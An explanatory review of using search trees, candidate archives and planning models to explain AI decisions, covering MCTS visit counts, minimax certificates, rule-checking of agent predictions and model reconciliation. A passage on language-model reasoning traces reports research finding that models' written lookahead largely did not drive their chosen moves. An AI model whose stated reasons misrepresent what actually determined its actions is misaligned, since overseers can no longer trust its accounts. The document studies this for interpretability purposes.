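# Search trees and candidate archives as explanations of AI decisions

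## What a search leaves on record

Some AI systems choose by search, examining many options before they settle on one. A chess program plays out sequences of moves and replies in memory before it moves a piece. A newer kind of system writes hundreds of candidate programs, runs them, and builds on the ones that score well. Along with an answer, both kinds produce a record of the options they examined and the scores they gave them. In games and planning, this record is a search tree, a branching structure of situations (nodes) joined by the actions that lead from one to the next (edges). In program-writing systems, it is a candidate archive, which holds the programs with their scores and ancestry.

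Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable to people, have proposed using such records to explain decisions after the fact. By contrast, a neural network that goes from input to action in one step leaves no record of rejected options. How well the proposal works depends on what the system stores and how it produced the stored numbers.

### Looking up and looking ahead

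*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes two ways a machine could in principle play perfect chess. It could look up the correct move in a dictionary of every possible position, or it could calculate every line of play to the end of the game and work backward. Neither is feasible. Shannon estimated that the dictionary would contain roughly 10^43 positions and that the calculation would involve 10^120 variations, which would take more than 10^90 years at one variation per microsecond.

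Modern systems approximate one or both of these. A policy network is something like a compressed and fallible version of the dictionary. It takes a situation and outputs a probability for each available action, and one run from input to output is called a forward pass. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, the documentation of an open-source chess program, describes a network that outputs 1,862 numbers, one for each move that could ever be legal. The program then masks out the moves that are illegal in the current position. The network computes those numbers from the board through dozens of layers of arithmetic. An engineer can save every intermediate value, but the saved values are not a list of alternatives with reasons attached. Feature attribution techniques give a partial explanation by marking which parts of an input influenced an output. But as Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations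 for Sequential Decision-Making*, they do not show how the action serves the longer goal or how the system would deal with the consequences.

Search approximates the calculation instead, and the strongest game programs combine it with a network. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues entered their program AlphaGo Zero in a tournament twice, once with its search and once as a network alone that played its most probable move. The network alone reached a rating of 3,055 and the full program 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point gap gives the stronger player a 75% chance of winning. An explanation of the network's most probable move before search would therefore often explain a move that the full program didn't play.

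The gap between playing with and without search is much smaller in Atari video games. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) found that MuZero played these games well from the policy network alone, and that extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations. They suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search during training. A search tree from such a system may show little more than that the search confirmed the network's first preference.

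### Minimax

A practical search has to stop before the end of the game and estimate who is ahead. Shannon's estimate adds up the values of White's pieces (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn), makes small corrections for weak pawns and mobility, and subtracts the same total for Black.

The minimax rule turns such estimates into a choice. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three possible replies to each. The program scores the nine resulting positions. Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, so each White move is worth only the minimum of its three scores. In Shannon's example the minima are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. That move and Black's best reply form the principal variation, the line of play that follows if both sides choose what the search rates best.

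A reader can easily find the reasons for White's choice in a tree this small. White avoids the second move because Black has a reply that leaves White seven points worse off, and the tree contains that reply. The estimate is a sum of things visible on the board, so the reader can also check it by counting the pieces.

This gets harder as the tree grows. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side produces about a thousand positions, and each further pair of moves multiplies that number by about a thousand. Programs therefore have to leave branches out. Some use alpha-beta pruning, which skips only branches that cannot change the result. Others concentrate on moves that look promising and may miss better ones.

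### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) takes the riskier course. It starts from the current situation alone and grows its tree by repeated simulations, usually one node at a time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a simulation into four phases:

1. Selection. The program walks down the tree from the current situation. At each node it takes the action with the highest selection score, and it stops when it reaches a situation that it has not yet examined.
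2. Expansion. It adds that situation to the tree. A network supplies a prior for each action available there, which is the probability the network gives the action before the search has examined it.
3. Evaluation. The network also outputs a value for the new situation, an estimate of how things will turn out from there. This is the leaf evaluation.
4. Backup. The program carries that value back along the path it took. Every action on the path gets one more visit and an updated mean value.

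AlphaGo Zero uses a single network call to expand a node and evaluate its position. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also played fast games out to the end to help judge a position. AlphaGo Zero dropped this, so the values in its tree come from the network unless a simulation reaches the end of the game.

Three numbers per action do the work: the visit count N, the mean value Q and the prior P. The selection score combines them:

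score = Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here s is the situation, a is the action, "total visits" counts the visits to all actions from s, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first term favours actions that have done well so far. The second favours actions that the network rated highly but the search has rarely visited, and it shrinks as visits to those actions accumulate. An action with no visits has no mean value, so the program has to assign one. According to Lc0, AlphaZero (the successor of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess) used zero, the value of a draw, while Lc0 subtracts a penalty from the parent's mean.

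After the last simulation, the program plays the action with the most visits, not the one with the highest selection score or the highest mean value. A high mean from a few visits is weak evidence, because one more visit might find a reply that refutes the move. An action collects many visits only if its value stays high as the search keeps returning to it.

### Three moves and a hundred simulations

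Consider a position with three legal moves, A, B and C. The search has run 100 simulations with c = 1, and values run from 0 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). The square root of 100 is 10, so the bonus for A is 0.50 × 10 / 73, or about 0.068.

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Mean value Q | Bonus | Selection score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 72 | 0.60 | 0.068 | 0.668 |
| B | 0.45 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.173 | 0.673 |
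| C | 0.05 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.125 | 0.675 |

The program plays A, which has by far the most visits. The selection scores are almost equal because each simulation goes to the move with the highest score, and the visit then lowers that move's bonus. A 101st simulation would go to C. If C's mean stayed at 0.55, its score would drop to about 0.65, and the simulation after that would go to B. Someone trying to learn why the program chose A would therefore need the visits and the means, since the final selection scores alone explain almost nothing about the choice.

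C has a better mean than B, yet the search visited it only 3 times, against 25 for B. Rearranging the formula shows that if all the scores have levelled out at about 0.67, a move's visits come to roughly P × 10 / (0.67 − Q) − 1, which gives 3 for C. With the same mean but B's prior of 0.45 instead of its own 0.05, C would have had about 36 visits at the same score level. So C got so few visits almost entirely because of its low prior, which the network produced in one forward pass before the search began.

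The search also records very little in three visits. The first visit evaluates the position after C, and the other two can examine at most two of the opponent's replies. The mean of 0.55 is the average of three network outputs.

Real searches can be more lopsided than this. The documentation of KataGo, an open-source Go program, includes a sample analysis with 500 visits. One move, with a prior of 0.893, received 495 visits, and the three other moves listed received four in total. The output gives a principal variation of eleven moves for the most-visited move, but for two of the others the variation contains only the move itself.

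### Archives of programs

The second kind of record comes from systems that search for a good program. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic loop in one such system, AlphaEvolve. The system samples a parent from the better-scoring programs it already has, and a language model edits the parent's code. An evaluator, ordinary code that the user usually supplies, runs the new program and scores the result. The system stores the new program with its score, and the higher scorers become parents in later rounds.

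One example is finding a graph on 50 points with as many connections as possible but no triangles and no cycles of length four. A direct search would add and remove connections one at a time. The evolutionary system instead edits a short program that builds the graph, and it scores the program by counting the connections and subtracting a penalty for forbidden shapes.

An archive entry holds at least the program's text, its scores, and a pointer to its parent. A fuller entry adds the prompt that the language model received and whatever the evaluator printed. A reader can follow the pointers back to trace a program's lineage, the chain of ancestors and edits that led to it.

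A node's mean value in MCTS averages the results the search found below it, and changes as the search continues. An archived program's score, by contrast, comes only from its own test, so finding out what its descendants achieved requires tracing them. An outsider can check the score by running the stored program again, which should give the same result because the evaluator is deterministic. Recomputing a leaf evaluation in MCTS only reproduces the network's estimate.

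Archiving is more complicated when the evolved programs are themselves searches, as they mostly were in the work of Georgiev and colleagues. They gave each program a fixed time, for instance 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and scored it by what it found. To repeat such a test, an outsider needs the object the program started from, so the archive has to keep that too. The researchers also report that programs evolved this way are hard to interpret, even where mathematicians could learn from studying the objects the programs found.

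### Faithful, complete, usable

An audit trail is a record that a system writes while it works so that an outsider can later reconstruct what it did and on what basis. A search tree in a computer's memory has to be saved before it can serve as one. After each move, AlphaGo Zero keeps the part of the tree below the move it played and discards the rest. In the example above, playing A would delete all the search results for B and C. In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) save the tree at every decision, including visit counts, value estimates, available actions and the links between nodes.

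The discarded branches matter because many requests for an explanation are contrastive questions, "why A rather than B?", where B, the foil, is the alternative the questioner had in mind. In *Explainable Search*, Baier and Kaisers imagine a chess student who is advised to move the bishop and wants to know whether the knight would have done as well. The saved record can be used to answer "why A rather than B?" reasonably well, because 25 simulations went through B and averaged 0.50, against 0.60 for A. There is less evidence for comparing A with C, which has only three visits and a low prior.

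Three tests apply to any such record. The first is whether it is faithful, meaning that it reports what determined the decision and not just a plausible reason for it. Visit counts pass easily because the program picks its move by comparing them. An explanation written afterwards, such as "A controls the centre", may describe the position correctly but give a reason that played no part in the choice. Researchers sometimes use "faithful" more loosely. Lu and colleagues assessed the faithfulness of generated explanations by checking whether they mentioned the key evidence, but an explanation can mention that evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

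A record is complete for a given question if it holds what is needed to answer it. The example tree is nearly complete for a question about B but badly incomplete for one about C, since it contains neither a proper examination of C nor any reason for the prior of 0.05. Some systems leave even less complete records. The nodes in MuZero's tree are internal states that the network computes, rather than board positions or game screens, and Schrittwieser and colleagues did not require these states to match the real situation. A saved copy of that tree contains actions and numbers, but a reader cannot look up what the board would have looked like.

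Finally, a person has to be able to use the record. Baier and Kaisers observe that trees with thousands of annotated nodes are hard to debug, even for the algorithm's designer. Even a single line can be hard to read. In the forum thread *Lc0 Evaluation Explanation*, jp, zullil and cma6 (2019) tried to work out what the letters in Lc0's printout meant, and one of them guessed that V stood for visits. Another user, crem, used an annotated line to explain that V is the network's own value for the position. Once the letters are understood, the line shows that the network's first value for the move was −0.12 and that the mean had fallen to −0.23 after 329 visits, so the move had turned out worse than it first looked.

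KataGo's sample output can be misread in a subtler way, because a configuration setting determines which side's winrates it reports. The output gives a winrate of 0.867 for the favourite, Q5, and 0.937 for D4, a move with two visits. These are almost certainly the opponent's chances, which would make D4 the worse move rather than a neglected better one like C. The evidence is the "lower confidence bound" for Q5, a deliberately cautious estimate of its winrate. The bound is 0.874, higher than the winrate itself, which makes sense only if the program computed it for one player and printed it for the other.

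## The view that the search tree is itself the explanation

The simplest proposal is to save the whole search tree and let people browse it. Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) take this view of a game-playing agent they built in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*. They hold that the tree is already an explanation, "a sound certificate of the decision", but concede that a person may find it impossible to understand in full. These claims are compatible because a person can check a certificate without understanding everything behind it.

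### A choice that anyone can recompute

In computer science, a certificate is an easily checked proof supplied by a program along with its output. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues write in *Certifying Algorithms* that its purpose is to show that no bug has corrupted that particular output. A program reporting that 91 is not prime could add "7 × 13", and the user could do the multiplication without knowing how the program found the factors.

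A saved minimax tree works in a similar way. In Shannon's example, where White's three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, anyone who has the nine scores can repeat the comparison and get the same move. Five of the scores are enough, because the reader must check that none of the three replies to the chosen move leaves White below +1, but needs only one bad reply to rule out each of the other moves.

For MCTS, an outsider can confirm the choice just by comparing visit counts. Checking the counts themselves takes more work. If the record includes every prior and leaf evaluation, and the program ran one simulation at a time without random noise, the outsider can replay the simulations with the selection formula and should get the same counts.

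The tree also breaks the decision into steps that a reader can check separately. In an agent that has learned its own model of the game, each step is a prediction of the next situation, an evaluation of a leaf, or a choice of which actions to leave out. A reader may find one prediction absurd and still accept the rest.

Recomputing the choice confirms that it follows from the scores, but the scores may be wrong. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) show what a stricter certificate requires in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*. Their planner has an exact description of the available actions, their costs and the goal. It uses A*, a standard search algorithm guided by estimates of the remaining cost, and outputs a plan with a proof that no cheaper one exists. The proof describes a set of situations, each paired with the cost of reaching it, and shows that the set contains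 the starting situation at cost zero, that no action leads out of the set, and that no goal situation in the set costs less than the plan. An independent program can verify the proof.

The estimates that guide A* also need a proof that they never exceed the true remaining cost. A learned leaf evaluation comes with no such proof, so the search tree of a game-playing agent is a weaker certificate. It proves only that the agent chose correctly given its own predictions.

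### Reasons lost in training

Supporters of the view contrast a searching agent with one that doesn't search. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that when an agent learns by trial and error from rewards and then acts on the current situation alone, the "why" behind its decisions is lost during learning. At most, the trained agent has the information that one action is worth more than another. Baier and Kaisers quote this argument in their case for explaining searches, since a searching agent can keep its whole tree and use it to discuss possible futures.

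The loss is easiest to see in Q-learning, a common training method. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. The correct values satisfy this equation:

Q(s,a) = r + γ × Σ P(s′|s,a) × max Q(s′,b)

Here r is the immediate reward, P(s′|s,a) is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The sum runs over all possible next situations, and the maximum over the actions b available in each. Training repeatedly moves the estimate toward the right-hand side, using situations the agent meets. This combines what could happen next, how likely it is and what the agent would then do into a single number, and the agent stores only that number. If A ends up at 0.7 and B at 0.6, a reader can't tell from those values whether A wins sooner or merely avoids a trap. A search computes similar terms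 while the agent is deciding, and a program can save them.

Some of the loss is avoidable. Sequeira and Gervasio's agent records how often it visits each situation and what follows each action, and they use these statistics to choose revealing video clips of its behaviour. Baier and Kaisers object that such records recover only the events that someone decided to track. Interpretability research would have to determine whether the reasons are gone from the network or only hard to read there.

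Most strong searching agents use a trained network to score their leaves, which also weakens the contrast. The tree explains why the agent preferred A to B by showing the situations each would lead to, but it doesn't explain why the network scored one of those situations at 0.7.

### Trees that do not determine the choice

A search tree is a certificate for a choice only if a fixed rule computes that choice from the tree. Language models that write out their reasoning often list moves and replies much as a search does, but no such rule connects the list to the move they play.

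Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested whether the lookahead that language models write out matters. They had 14 models, including older open ones such as DeepSeek-R1, play four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board, and collected 9,696 reasoning texts. Another language model turned each text into a tree, which the researchers used to predict the moves. For every model they fitted, a rule that scored only the positions directly after each candidate move predicted better than full minimax over the same tree.

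The researchers also edited the reasoning of three models and let the models choose again. Deleting the conclusion and everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. When they put back only the paragraphs on the move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Putting back the deeper lookahead too lowered that rate by at most 2.1 percentage points. Someone who read these trees as explanations would have taken the deeper lines as reasons for the choice, although those lines had almost no effect on it.

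Newer agents store real trees but have the same gap. In *TreeFlex* (2026), each node holds a summary written by the model, the model's context and a snapshot of its working environment, so that work can resume from any node. The language model picks the node to continue from "without a fixed rule", so an outsider can't recompute the choice from a formula. *Atlas* (2026) displays an AI research agent's run as a tree in which deferred and ruled-out paths stay visible, with recorded reasons for the ruled-out ones. That makes rejected options much easier to find than in a long log. But given what Chen and colleagues found, a reader can't assume that the recorded reason is why the agent ruled out a path.

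### An early attempt in chess

Lam and colleagues wrote that they had found no earlier principled study of search trees as explanations, but there was at least one earlier attempt to generate explanations from them. In *Experimental and theoretical validation of a new search algorithm*, Coplan (1983) describes building VIRGO, a machine that solved chess combinations, and writing programs that explained its solutions in English.

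Coplan's method finds the purpose of a move by leaving it out and seeing what goes wrong. In one problem, White begins with bishop to g5, Black's rook goes to f7, and White's bishop then moves to f4. The method skips the first move, plays bishop to f4 at once, and uses the machine to find Black's best reply, which is knight to f7. It then tries the same reply in the original line, where that move is illegal because the rook is already on f7. So the purpose of the first move was to draw the rook to a square where it blocks the knight.

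Coplan did not think the tree itself was an explanation. In the thesis, Coplan argues that printing it "would not help" because it might have thousands of branches. The method also uses new queries to the machine instead of relying on the stored tree alone.

### The Tug of War agent

Lam and colleagues tested their view on Tug of War, a strategy game they made with the StarCraft 2 engine. The map has two lanes, and each player has a base in each lane. Every 30 seconds, the players can spend money on buildings that produce three types of unit: marines, immortals and banelings. The units march and fight on their own. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins, and if no base has fallen after 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses. At each decision, a player can have from tens to tens of thousands of possible purchases.

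The agent has three learned parts. A transition model predicts the situation 30 seconds later from the current situation and both players' purchases. An action ranker orders the possible purchases by estimated quality, and a value function estimates the probability of winning. The ranker and the value function are the same network, a Q-function of the kind described above, because the agent values a situation by its best-ranked action. This network gives a separate probability for each way the game can end, so a leaf at least shows which base the agent is likely to destroy.

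At the root, the search combines each of the agent's 20 best-ranked purchases with 10 enemy purchases, which makes 200 predicted situations. From each of these, it combines 5 agent purchases with 3 enemy purchases. This gives 200 × 15 = 3,000 leaves, one minute of game time ahead, and the agent picks its purchase by minimax.

A reader can confirm that choice by checking only 125 of the 3,000 leaves. For the chosen purchase, the reader has to go through all 10 enemy replies, find one good follow-up to each, and check the 3 replies to that follow-up, which comes to 30 leaves. For each of the 19 rejected purchases, the reader needs only one damaging enemy reply and one answer to each of the 5 follow-ups, which comes to 5 leaves per purchase, or 95 in all.

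Each situation in the tree is a readable list of the health of the bases, the buildings, and the number of units of each type in each quarter of a lane. The interface first shows only the principal variation, and the user can then open alternatives beside it. At one decision, the favoured purchase was one marine building and one immortal building in the top lane, with an 88.8% chance of winning by destroying the enemy's top base. The fourth-best purchase scored 84.0%, and a user could open both lines to compare the predicted battles.

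### The flaws they found

Three of the system's main software developers and two of the agent's principal designers looked for flaws together, for about four hours in all. They collected 13 games that the agent had lost. Early decisions turned out to be uninformative, since almost every purchase had the same estimated chance of winning. The group therefore concentrated on moments just before that estimate dropped sharply, and on decisions where it varied visibly between purchases. They found errors of several kinds:

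| Part at fault | Prediction in the tree | Why it is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transition model | A nearly destroyed base has more health 30 seconds later | Damage is permanent |
| Transition model | The enemy has two immortals in the bottom lane | The enemy owns no building that produces them |
| Transition model | Different purchases in the top lane lead to different numbers of marines in the bottom lane | Purchases in one lane do not affect the other |
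| Value function, or the construction of the tree | The agent still has a chance of winning after its base falls to about zero health | The game would be over |
| Value function | Two almost identical lines end in a likely win, one through the top base and one through the bottom | The final situations are too similar to justify the switch |

Lam and colleagues reason that their search method is sound, so any poor play must come from inaccurate learned parts. The error about the fallen base weakens part of this argument. They acknowledge that the error might come from the procedure that builds the tree, which should have counted a base with almost no health as destroyed and stopped there. Recomputing the minimax values would not have exposed the error, because the values were correct for the tree that was built.

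### Limits of the case study

The five users had built the system. They knew what the transition model had been trained on and where it was likely to be weak, so their success is poor evidence that anyone else could do the same. Lam and colleagues defend this choice of users by arguing that experts will be the first to benefit from such tools. They also admit that searching trees of this size without guidance is like looking for a needle in a haystack.

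The study also had no control group. Another team might have found the same errors without trees, by feeding recorded situations to the transition model and comparing its predictions with what happened next. The tree has an advantage over such a test because it contains the predictions the agent based its decisions on, including those about purchases that nobody made. The study didn't measure how much that helped.

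The group also picked only games the agent had lost. If the same errors are just as common in games it won, they may have had little to do with the losses.

### Checking every prediction automatically

The best reply to these objections is that a person can see many of the flaws without understanding the whole tree. A base cannot regain health, so any prediction that it does is wrong, whatever the other 2,999 leaves contain. If a person can state such a rule, a program can check it throughout the tree. Lam and colleagues wrote a script that searched six of the lost games for predicted increases in base health. In four of them it found the error shortly before the defeat, and some of the increases were larger than 10%.

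Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, turned this into a general method. They stored the trees in a database and let users write rules as queries, such as one that finds every prediction in which a base gains health. They tested it on one game lost by an agent that won 80% to 90% of its games against opponents that did not search. The game had 29 decisions and 103,520 predicted transitions. The enemy's top base gained health in 26,540 of these transitions, about a quarter, and the agent's own top base did so in 2,403. Another query found 663 situations with immortals on the field and no building to produce them, 611 of them in the tree for the last decision before the defeat.

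The method also worked for people who hadn't built the agent. Seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning wrote 126 rules in two-hour sessions that included a half-hour tutorial. The researchers judged that 98 of the rules must always hold and 12 usually hold, while 16 rested on a mistake about the game. A related study, *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021), likewise reports that participants could use such explanations to prove the agent's predictions false.

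Such checks find only errors that break a known rule. A prediction that underestimates the damage from an attack by half may break none. Leaf evaluations are even harder to check, because nobody knows the true chance of winning in most situations. *Beyond Value* partly gets around this with symmetry rules, such as that the chance of winning should stay the same if the two lanes swap places. Testing these rules requires running the network on altered situations that were never in the tree. All the rules also depend on readable situations, so they can't be applied to systems like MuZero.

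Counting broken rules also doesn't show which errors affected the decision. One prediction the program flagged raised a base's health from 1,991 to 1,994 out of a possible 2,000, which is unlikely to have made a difference. With the stored tree, someone could correct the faulty situation, rerun the value function on it, recompute the minimax values and see whether the agent would still make the same purchase.

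## The view that explanations come from the planning model

Researchers in explainable planning, the field that develops explanations for plans computed from an explicit model, answer questions mainly by changing something and running the planner again. A planner takes a starting situation, a goal and a model that lists the available actions with their conditions, effects and costs. It returns a plan, a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. On this view, an explanation should draw on the model and the plans it allows, and the search behind a particular plan mainly interests programmers.

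Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) set out this position in *Explainable Planning*. They argue that someone who questions a plan doesn't usually want the steps of the algorithm retold in plain English. Many planners pick actions using a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, often computed from a simplified version of the problem. "A scored 11 and B scored 14" means nothing to a person who doesn't know what the heuristic measures, though it may be accurate. Fox and colleagues accept such a comparison as an explanation only if someone translates the numbers into terms the user cares about. They also reject "because it got me closer to the goal", which is true of almost any action in a plan. In their account, people ask for explanations because they think the system has knowledge they lack.

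The planning model is a natural source of explanations because people can read it. By convention, it describes what each action does but not when to use it, so someone who knows the domain, such as a warehouse or a power grid, can follow the model without knowing how the planner works. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, calls these explanations model-based and reports that they make up most of the field's work. The alternative, algorithm-based explanation, mostly helps experts debug a planner.

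### Six questions

Fox and colleagues list six questions that a planning system should be able to answer:

1. Why did you do that?
2. Why didn't you do something else?
3. Why is your plan cheaper, safer or more efficient than mine?
4. Why can't you do that?
5. Why do I need to replan now?
6. Why don't I need to replan now?

The first question is often a form of the second, since people tend to ask it when they would have done something different. The third may arise because the planner and the user are measuring different things. If the planner minimised time and the user cares about money, a separate program can calculate the cost of both plans.

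The last two questions come up while a plan is running. In one of Fox and colleagues' examples, an underwater vehicle is inspecting a site and discovers at time 215 that two waypoints are not connected. The monitoring software has a list of the facts the plan depends on, which includes this connection because the vehicle was due to travel along it at time 401. The software can therefore identify the fact that changed and the later action that will fail.

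People seem to ask about decisions more than about algorithms. For *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people animations of three plans and collected 168 questions, 157 of them "why" questions. For two of the animations, the instructions limited people to questions about decisions or actions in the plan, which made this result likely. But people could ask anything about the other animation, and 65 of their 67 questions were still "why" questions.

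### Forcing the alternative

To answer "why A rather than B?", Fox and colleagues propose this procedure:

1. Follow the original plan to the point where the user would have chosen B.
2. Apply B there instead of A.
3. Plan again from the resulting situation.
4. Compare the total cost of the new plan with that of the original.

Suppose a van leaves a depot with one parcel for a clinic and one for a school, and doesn't need to return. The depot is 5 minutes from the clinic and 8 minutes from the school, and the clinic and the school are 7 minutes apart. The planner sends the van to the clinic first, which takes 5 + 7 = 12 minutes. The user asks why it doesn't go to the school first. The planner then makes a new plan that must start with the school. That plan takes 8 + 7 = 15 minutes, so the explanation is that the user's suggestion would take 3 minutes longer.

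Suppose a new road cuts the drive from the depot to the school to 4 minutes. A planner that stops at the first valid plan may still return the clinic-first round at 12 minutes. Forcing the round to start at the school now gives 4 + 7 = 11 minutes. By asking the question, the user has found a better plan and should take it. A planner is unlikely to miss this when there are only two stops, but it could easily miss something similar when there are fifty.

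A faster plan proves that the original was not the best. A slower plan proves less, because in a larger problem the planner might find a plan with B that takes 15 minutes but fail to find one that takes 11. Ruling that out requires a proof that no faster plan with B exists, like the optimality proofs that Dold, Helmert and colleagues' planner produces.

### When the planner undoes B

The procedure can also fail if the planner reverses B and returns to its original plan. Fox and colleagues suggest forbidding the planner to return to the situation in which the user intervened. It may still rejoin the original plan a few steps later, but then the user can at least compare the costs of the two plans up to that point.

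*Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move two pallets to their shelves. In the original plan, Tom drives away from a shelf where a pallet is waiting, and Jerry delivers both pallets. The user asks why Tom doesn't pick that pallet up. When the planner has to make Tom load it, Tom puts it straight back on the same shelf, and Jerry delivers it as before. The plan's cost rises from 20.0 to 23.5, but the increase reflects only the wasted handling. When the user asks for a plan in which Tom takes the pallet to its destination, the planner finds one with a cost of 21.5.

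Cashmore and colleagues propose testing whether B is redundant by removing it from the new plan and checking whether the plan still works. If the plan works without B, the planner should keep searching, perhaps with extra constraints that rule out other ways of reaching the goal. They leave open how a program could work out useful constraints by itself.

### Writing the question into the model

Krarup and colleagues turn the user's question into a constraint and add it to the model. If the user asks why the plan doesn't include action B, the system adds the fact "B has happened", which is false at the start. Performing B makes it true, and the goal now requires it. To forbid an action, the system adds the fact "this action has not happened", which starts out true and becomes false if the planner uses the action. Other constraints fix the order of two actions or confine an action to a time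 window.

An ordinary planner can solve the restricted problem without changes to its code. A separate program then checks the resulting plan against the original model, so the user doesn't have to trust the altered one. Users can add further constraints one at a time until they accept a plan or give up.

A constraint of this kind lets the planner rearrange earlier steps to suit B, which can change the answer. In Krarup and colleagues' version of the warehouse, the user suggests that Tom load the waiting pallet on first reaching its shelf, before setting the shelf up. If the system takes this to mean that Tom must load the pallet at that moment, the plan reaches a dead end, because both robots are then holding pallets, a robot with a pallet can't set up a shelf, and no shelf is ready to receive one. If the system takes it to mean that Tom must load the pallet at some point, the planner finds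 a plan that takes 23.5 minutes instead of 20.0.

The constraint alone doesn't make B useful. When Krarup and colleagues required Tom to set up a shelf that neither delivery needed, the planner had Tom set it up and then ignore it, and the plan took 23.0 minutes. They then tried a stricter constraint that marks every fact B makes true, and every fact that later actions produce with the help of a marked one. At least one part of the goal must be marked. This time Tom put a pallet on the extra shelf, picked it up again and carried on, and the plan took 29.0 minutes. B now formally contributed to the goal, but the detour was still pointless.

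Krarup and colleagues also tested the method on 840 restricted problems made from randomly generated questions about 12 planning problems. The planner usually took about as long as it had on the original problem, but in 86 cases it found no plan within the time limit, normally three minutes. On the harder problems, many of the questions led to better plans than the original. The largest improvement cut a plan's duration by about 85, from 256. If a random question can lead to a plan that is a third shorter, there was probably no good reason for the original choice, and the user is right to question the plan.

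### Correcting the user's model

Even a successful rerun may not reveal why the planner made a choice. Fox and colleagues discuss two planetary rovers that must collect a rock sample, a soil sample and an image. In the original plan, Rover 0 takes the rock sample, Rover 1 does everything else, and the work takes 53 time units. When the planner is rerun without Rover 0's sampling action, it gives all the work to Rover 1, and the plan takes 63 units. The user might then ask why Rover 1 does everything. If the user requires the plan to use Rover 0 in some way, the planner adds a pointless drive, and if the user requires Rover 0 to achieve one of the goals, with its rock sampling still ruled out, the planner finds no plan.

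The actual reason is in the problem description. Rover 0 can't reach the soil, and only Rover 1 has a camera that can take the image, so rock sampling is the only useful thing Rover 0 can do. A user who knew those two facts wouldn't have needed the reruns.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues introduced model reconciliation in 2017 and later tested it on people. The method assumes that a plan looks wrong to a user because the user's model of the problem differs from the planner's. The explanation is the smallest change to the user's model that makes the plan look right.

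In the delivery example, suppose the new road is closed and the planner's model includes the closure, but the user thinks the road is open. The user therefore expects the school-first round to take 11 minutes, so the planner's 12-minute round looks like a mistake. The explanation is a single correction, that the drive from the depot to the school takes 8 minutes, not 4. With that change, the user also gets 15 minutes for the school-first round. The user may be wrong about the van's fuel consumption too, but the explanation leaves that out because it doesn't affect which round is faster.

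In *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024) give a version in formal logic. Let K be the set of statements the user believes and φ the statement that needs explaining, such as "the clinic-first round is fastest". An explanation consists of statements E⁺ to add from the system's model and statements E⁻ to remove from the user's, such that

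(K ∪ E⁺) \ E⁻ ⊨ φ

The symbol ⊨ means that the statements on the left logically imply the one on the right. In the example, E⁺ contains "the drive takes 8 minutes" and E⁻ contains "the drive takes 4 minutes".

### Uncertain users and draining batteries

Vasileiou and colleagues identify three assumptions that the method usually relies on, each of which can be false: the system's model is correct, the system has access to an approximation of the user's model, and both models are deterministic.

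If the road is open and the planner's map is out of date, the explanation leads the user to give up a true belief. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) formalizes a kind of reconciliation in which the user can correct the system's model or suggest actions for its plan. This is closer to how two people would settle such a disagreement.

The user's model is also difficult to obtain. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that an assistive robot has this model, because users would have to spell out everything they believe. Its method doesn't need an explicit copy of the user's model. It covers disagreements about the current state of the world, such as where an object is, as well as disagreements about which plan is best.

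Vasileiou and colleagues relax the third assumption for the user's model. They assign a weight to each statement the user might believe, and make the probability of any combination of facts proportional to e raised to the sum of the weights of the statements it satisfies. A single statement with a weight of 2 has a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88, if no other statement affects it. A good explanation raises the probability of φ in the user's model while conflicting as little as possible with what the user probably believes. The method still treats the system's own model as certain, so it handles uncertainty about the user better than uncertainty about the world.

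Sarwar extends both reruns and reconciliation to hybrid systems, which combine discrete actions with quantities that change continuously, such as a robot's battery charge. A failed rerun is especially hard to interpret in these systems because no algorithm can decide for every hybrid problem whether a plan exists. If the planner finds no plan with B, B may be impossible, or the planner may have missed a plan that exists. Sarwar adds a separate check that tries to prove, within fixed bounds, that no plan exists.

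When no plan exists, the user needs to know why. In one of Sarwar's warehouse examples, a route looks possible on the map, but some floor cells drain the battery faster than others. One of Sarwar's methods looks for a set of constraints that can't all be satisfied together, but could be if any one were dropped, and uses it to correct the user's model. Another identifies places that every route to the goal must pass through, then looks for the stretch between them where the task fails.

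### A new search is not the old one

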